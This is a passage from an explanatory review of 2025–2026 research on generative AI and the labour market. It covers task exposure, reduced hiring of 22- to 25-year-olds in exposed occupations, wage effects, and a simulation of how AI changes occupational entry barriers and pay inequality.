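| Travel agent | Planning and selling tours (13.5); working out the cost of a trip (13.4) | Printing or requesting tickets (12.0); collecting payment (11.5) |
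| Property manager | Keeping sales records (12.8); comparing rents with the market (12.6) | Securing loans; negotiating with architects; meeting boards |

Appel and colleagues suggest that, if schooling is a usable proxy for expertise, Autor and Thompson's theory might predict that technical writers and travel agents will grow in number but earn less, while property managers will shrink in number but earn more.

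The travel agent example shows how artificial this exercise can be. The exercise removes planning, which kept many agents in work, and leaves them with tasks that online booking took over years ago. If AI took over planning too, there might be little left for less skilled newcomers to do.

Schooling is also only a rough proxy for expertise. Connecting wires to a circuit breaker needs little formal education, but most graduates couldn't do it safely. Electricians score highly on Autor and Thompson's measure, so which part of a job counts as expert could depend on the measure used. Both measures are averages, so neither shows whether AI has taken the hardest task.

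People who use AI for a task may still do part of it themselves. In 52 per cent of conversations on Claude's consumer service, people were learning, getting feedback or working through a task with the model, and in 45 per cent they handed the task over. A task could count as covered even if it appeared in only 15 conversations in the whole sample. Claude failed more often on harder tasks, so an expert may still have to check the result.

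The conversations date from November 2025, so they understate what later models can do. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Appel and colleagues quote its estimates of two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about five hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released just after they collected their data. People probably use later models for more tasks, but those tasks aren't necessarily harder. Among firms that connect Claude to their own software, office and administrative tasks rose by 3 percentage points in three months, to 13 per cent of use, and much of that work is routine.

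Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 14,000 American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw the ten most important tasks in their occupations and said which they did and which they used generative AI for. Use was highest in data analysis, interpretation and writing, and lowest in manual work and personal services. This broadly matches the pattern of use found for Claude.

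In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers used AI. But even for the tasks where AI use was most common, at least 30 per cent of the people who did them worked without it.

Bick and colleagues doubt that chat records can show reliably which occupational tasks AI does. The software that sorts the chats usually has no information about the user's job, so it relies on generic labels. It put more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations under editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 per cent of workers. An accountant's request to polish a report may be classified as an editor's task. When Bick and colleagues compared their survey with three sets of chat data, including an earlier release from Anthropic, the correlation between any two sources was never above 0.4. The 14.4-year figure is therefore decent evidence that people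 use AI for office work done by educated workers, but weak evidence about which tasks a particular job will lose.

The survey also raises doubts about exposure scores, which explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on the score used. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores suggested, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Most studies of pay and employment compare occupations by exposure, so they include many workers who have hardly used AI.

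### Jobs for young workers

The largest effects on employment so far appear among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and divided occupations into fifths using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

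| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

If young people's employment in exposed occupations had also grown by 10 per cent, it would now be at 110 per cent of its old level. It is at 89 per cent, which is 19 per cent lower. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young workers, since those in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

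The losses were largest in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. In occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Where people used Claude more for assistance, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI caused the losses, although Bick and colleagues' doubts about chat data apply to it.

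The 2025 edition's headline figure was a 13 per cent decline, based on data up to July 2025. That figure came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to each firm, whereas the new edition's headline figure comes from the simpler comparison above. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has since widened by 4 percentage points. Comparing the two headline figures would overstate the increase as 6 points.

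Brynjolfsson and colleagues also improved how they link ADP's occupation codes to outside data such as the exposure scores, and filled in missing codes. Their comparisons within firms were sensitive to these changes. Under the 2025 edition's rules for choosing firms, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth shrinks from about 11 per cent to about 5 per cent and is no longer statistically significant. The decline in the next fifth grows from about 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

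Other causes may account for part of the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. The adjustment might remove a real effect of AI, because language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge taught in formal education. It might also remove the effect of something else on graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

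Young people's employment in exposed occupations also began to fall relative to other jobs in mid-2020, long before ChatGPT, after a boom early in the pandemic. By November 2022 it was back to about its 2018–2019 level. The decline then continued for more than three years, which a return to normal alone would not explain.

The gap may be this large only among ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Both sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. In education, health and public administration, the American Community Survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing faster.

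Another study from Anthropic found weaker signs of the same slowdown in hiring. Its researchers used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They ranked occupations by the share of work that language models could speed up and that people already used Claude for at work, giving extra weight to full automation. Computer programmers ranked highest, with 75 per cent of their work covered.

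The researchers then counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. Entry into unexposed occupations held steady at about 2 per cent a month. Entry into the most exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant. People over 25 showed no such drop.

Unemployment among workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations barely changed relative to workers with no exposure. The researchers could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so they would have seen large-scale dismissals. But unemployment figures can easily miss young people who fail to get a first job, because many have no previous occupation for the survey to record and some stay in education instead of looking for work.

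### Pay in exposed occupations

In the payroll data, pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed jobs at every age. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relation to exposure. But base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed jobs.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found the reverse, with lower pay and no clear effect on employment. They used government data for 2018 to 2025 on 431 occupations in knowledge-intensive services, such as finance, information and professional services. They compared occupations in the same industry and adjusted for how easily people could do each job remotely.

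Between 2022 and 2025, real median hourly pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure fell by 4.9 per cent relative to pay in an occupation at the 10th percentile. This figure compares changes in pay, so the more exposed occupation may well still pay more. Employment showed no detectable change.

The size of the pay effect is uncertain. The same comparison gives 6.7 per cent for 2024, but the result depends on the weights used to make exposed and unexposed occupations comparable. An alternative set of weights makes the average effect since 2022 about 50 per cent larger. Without the adjustment, the effect is about a quarter of its original size, though still negative.

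Azar and colleagues found larger falls in pay for new jobs. They used data from Revelio, a company that collects online CVs and job advertisements, to compare jobs within the same firm. By the first half of 2026, the same difference in exposure was associated with a fall of 8.7 per cent in advertised pay and 10.8 per cent in starting pay. Revelio estimates starting pay from several sources and the features of the job, so advertised pay is the more direct evidence. Pay for new jobs would plausibly fall first, because employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff.

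Starting pay fell most in junior positions, by 7.5 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent in mid-level positions. The estimate for senior positions was 1.8 per cent and not statistically significant. In junior positions, pay fell for people of every age, and the estimated fall was largest for those over 40. The fall in pay therefore seems to depend more on a person's rank than on their age.

Workers in exposed jobs also changed employers less often. The share who moved straight to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, while the share who left for a longer period out of work did not rise. Pay had less effect than before on whether workers left. Azar and colleagues conclude that employers can now hold pay down with less risk of losing staff.

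The two studies have conflicting findings on starting pay, and it isn't clear why. The payroll records show actual salaries across all industries, but only for ADP's clients. Azar and colleagues cover many more firms, but only in knowledge-intensive services. They also compare pay within firms, which removes differences between employers that remain in the payroll averages.

### What the results imply about supply and demand

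The method that worked backwards from the pay and numbers of clerks can also be applied to these results. With both elasticities set to 1, the implied shifts, in logarithms and relative to less exposed jobs, are:

| | Pay | Employment | Demand shift | Supply shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations in knowledge-intensive services | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations | 0 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

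The first row is consistent with an occupation that has lost tasks and become easier to enter. But a fall in demand alone could also explain it if exposed workers have few other jobs to go to and so accept lower pay instead of leaving. Employment may have fallen by too little to detect. If it fell by 3 per cent, lower demand would explain both changes if the elasticity of labour supply were 0.6.

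If supply did increase, it may have done so without anyone becoming newly qualified, because more people are willing to stay in their present job at a given wage when other employers offer fewer openings. Azar and colleagues say their estimates cannot distinguish between lower demand for exposed tasks, more selective employers and workers who find it hard to move into less exposed work.

In the second row, unchanged pay implies that demand and supply fell equally, whatever the elasticities. This could happen if AI took over the easy work that juniors used to do, so that employers wanted fewer juniors and fewer juniors had the experience for the remaining work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that opposing effects on pay may cancel out. They also suggest a simpler explanation: pay is slow to adjust. In that case, pay has not yet settled where the supply and demand curves cross, employment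 follows demand, and the calculated fall in supply is not real.

Employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Among older people, the household survey shows no fall in entry into these jobs and no evidence of a surge. If AI were mainly opening occupations to less qualified people, we would expect more newcomers, so lower demand is the more likely explanation so far, at least for young workers.

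None of these studies can properly test Autor and Thompson's theory, because they rank occupations by exposure without distinguishing whether AI takes the harder or the easier tasks. A technical writer and a property manager could have the same exposure score. If pay fell for one and rose for the other, the average might show almost no change, much as it did for routine work. Hampole and colleagues also measured how concentrated exposure was within a job, but that doesn't identify which tasks were the expert ones either.

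Results for young workers and for whole occupations can differ because young workers are a small share of the total. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the payroll sample. Where they make up a tenth of an occupation, a 19 per cent shortfall in their employment reduces the occupation's total employment by only about 2 per cent. A study of whole occupations could easily miss a change that small, especially since firms that stop hiring juniors keep most of their existing staff.

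Juniors and seniors with the same job title also do different work. AI might take over writing a junior analyst's summaries while making the senior analyst who used to read them more productive. Demand would then fall for juniors and rise for seniors, even though both have the same exposure score. The effect on the whole occupation could grow later if fewer juniors learn through easy tasks and become seniors.

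### Simulating the two forces separately

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, adapted Autor and Thompson's theory to simulate how AI could change pay across US occupations. In the model, they can switch off one force to see what the other would do alone, which researchers can't do in the labour market. They do not measure how AI has changed pay.

The model keeps the original theory's single scale of expertise but calculates an occupation's entry requirement differently:

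R = (weighted average of r^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where r is the expertise each task needs and ρ sets how much the hardest tasks count. If ρ is 1, the requirement is a simple weighted average. As ρ grows very large, only the hardest task matters, which is Autor and Thompson's rule. Hosseini and Lichtinger use the average and report that their main findings hold for a wide range of values. Among the occupations they qualify for, workers are more likely to choose one that pays more, but personal preferences also affect the choice.

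AI can change the training an occupation requires by taking over tasks, as in the original theory, or by making the remaining tasks easier for people. Suppose a job has four equally important tasks that need 1, 4, 12 and 12 months of training.

| | Average training | Longest training |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 7.25 months | 12 months |
| AI takes over the one-month task | 9.33 months | 12 months |
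| AI also cuts the other tasks to 1, 4 and 4 months | 3 months | 4 months |

Automation alone raises the average requirement in this job, but once AI also helps with the remaining tasks, more people qualify on either measure. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite some direct evidence for this second effect. In a randomised experiment by Cruces and colleagues (2026), an AI assistant narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated people solving a business problem. In a study of Brazil by de Souza (2026), AI in production settings increased the employment of young and low-skilled workers by letting them do more complex tasks.

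To measure entry barriers, Hosseini and Lichtinger took 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations from O*NET and followed these steps:

1. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, graded the expertise each task needs from 1 to 5 and estimated the training time. Typical times ranged from about a week for grade 1 to five years for grade 5.
2. The model judged how much of each task AI could do. The researchers removed the 21 per cent of tasks that it rated at least 80 per cent automatable.
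3. The model graded every task again on the assumption that the worker had a capable AI assistant. The share of tasks at grade 4 fell from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent.
4. The researchers calculated each occupation's new requirement and counted how many more workers would meet it. They call this the potential supply shift.

An additional 11 per cent of the US workforce would qualify for the average occupation. Tasks becoming easier accounted for more of this increase than automation did. The researchers had no direct record of workers' expertise, so they assumed that people have exactly the expertise their current job requires. This ignores overqualified workers, although an alternative measure based on education gave similar results.

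AI could automate about 30 per cent of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers, but the effect on who qualifies for each job depends on which tasks those are. For teaching assistants they include harder tasks such as grading, and almost 30 per cent of the workforce would newly qualify. For aerospace engineers they are mainly easier tasks such as record-keeping, and the number of qualified people would hardly change. Few workers have nearly enough expertise to be aerospace engineers, so even a much lower requirement would admit few of them.

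On the demand side, Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated how much working time AI could save in each occupation, which averaged 17 per cent. If the rest of the economy stays the same, the change in an occupation's pay is approximately

change in log pay = [(σ − 1) × share of time saved − N] / (σ + ε)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the outputs of different occupations, and ε is the elasticity of labour supply. N is the number of newly qualified people who would take the job at its present wage, as a share of those already in it. This is the earlier model of supply and demand, with a specific cause for each shift. The demand shift is (σ − 1) times the time saved, and the supply shift is N.

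The result depends heavily on σ. Suppose AI saves 10 per cent of the time in an occupation, N is 0.30 and ε is 1. Log pay rises by about 0.02 if σ is 5, because many customers switch to the occupation's cheaper output, but falls by about 0.07 if σ is 2.

The full simulation sets σ to 5 and lets workers move between all the occupations they qualify for.

| Scenario | Variance of log pay | Pay at the 90th percentile, as a multiple of the 10th |
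|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.201 | 3.2 |
| AI only makes occupations easier to enter | 0.187 | 2.9 |
| AI only saves time | 0.253 | 3.9 |
| Both | 0.230 | 3.5 |

Easier entry alone makes pay more equal. Pay falls in middle-paid occupations as newcomers arrive and rises in the lowest-paid ones as workers leave for better jobs. It changes little in the highest-paid occupations, where few people come close to qualifying. Time savings alone make pay less equal because they are larger in expert, well-paid occupations. Together, the two raise inequality between occupations, because easier entry offsets only part of the effect of the time savings.

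We can be more confident that the two forces oppose each other than that productivity has the larger effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that estimates of σ for skilled and unskilled labour are usually between 1.4 and 2. Occupations may be closer substitutes than such broad groups, which would justify a higher value, but a lower value would weaken the productivity effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger also took time savings from Eloundou and colleagues' older exposure scores but used a much newer model to judge entry barriers, so their estimates of the two forces assume different generations of AI.

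The main simulation also leaves out displacement, in which firms use AI instead of workers. In the simulation, time savings therefore always increase demand for an occupation's workers, and demand never becomes saturated. When Hosseini and Lichtinger added displacement in an extension, its effect on inequality ranged from a large increase to a decrease, depending on assumptions that are hard to check. Without displacement, the model is a poor guide to the recent fall in hiring of young people, which looks more like lower demand.

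Easier entry could also take years to have much effect, so a lack of newcomers by 2026 would not refute the theory. In a second version of the model, workers must retrain to change occupation, and another language model estimated how long each move would take with and without AI. By its estimates, AI cuts the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89. The variance of log pay in the model eventually falls by about 9 per cent, with half of the change in the first five years and 80 per cent within nine years.

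Some of the model's long-run results are hard to believe. The number of lawyers, judges and related workers more than doubles, and their pay falls by about a sixth. The model accounts for the difficulty of entering some occupations, including licensed professions, but it multiplies this difficulty by the retraining time. When AI shortens training, the model therefore also lowers the barrier from licensing, even though bar associations would not have to relax their requirements.

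A study of job advertisements comes closer to testing the theory on actual pay. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) analysed hundreds of millions of advertisements in 39 countries and separated automation that raises the expertise an occupation requires from automation that lowers it. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose where automation raised the required expertise but not where it lowered it. A fall in demand that affected all exposed occupations alike would not produce this difference, so the result supports the idea that it matters which kind of task is automated.

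The study's employment results are harder to interpret. Employers advertised fewer jobs in more exposed occupations, which suggests lower demand, but they also advertise less when fewer staff leave. Azar and colleagues found that workers in exposed jobs had become less likely to leave, so fewer advertisements need not mean that fewer people are employed.
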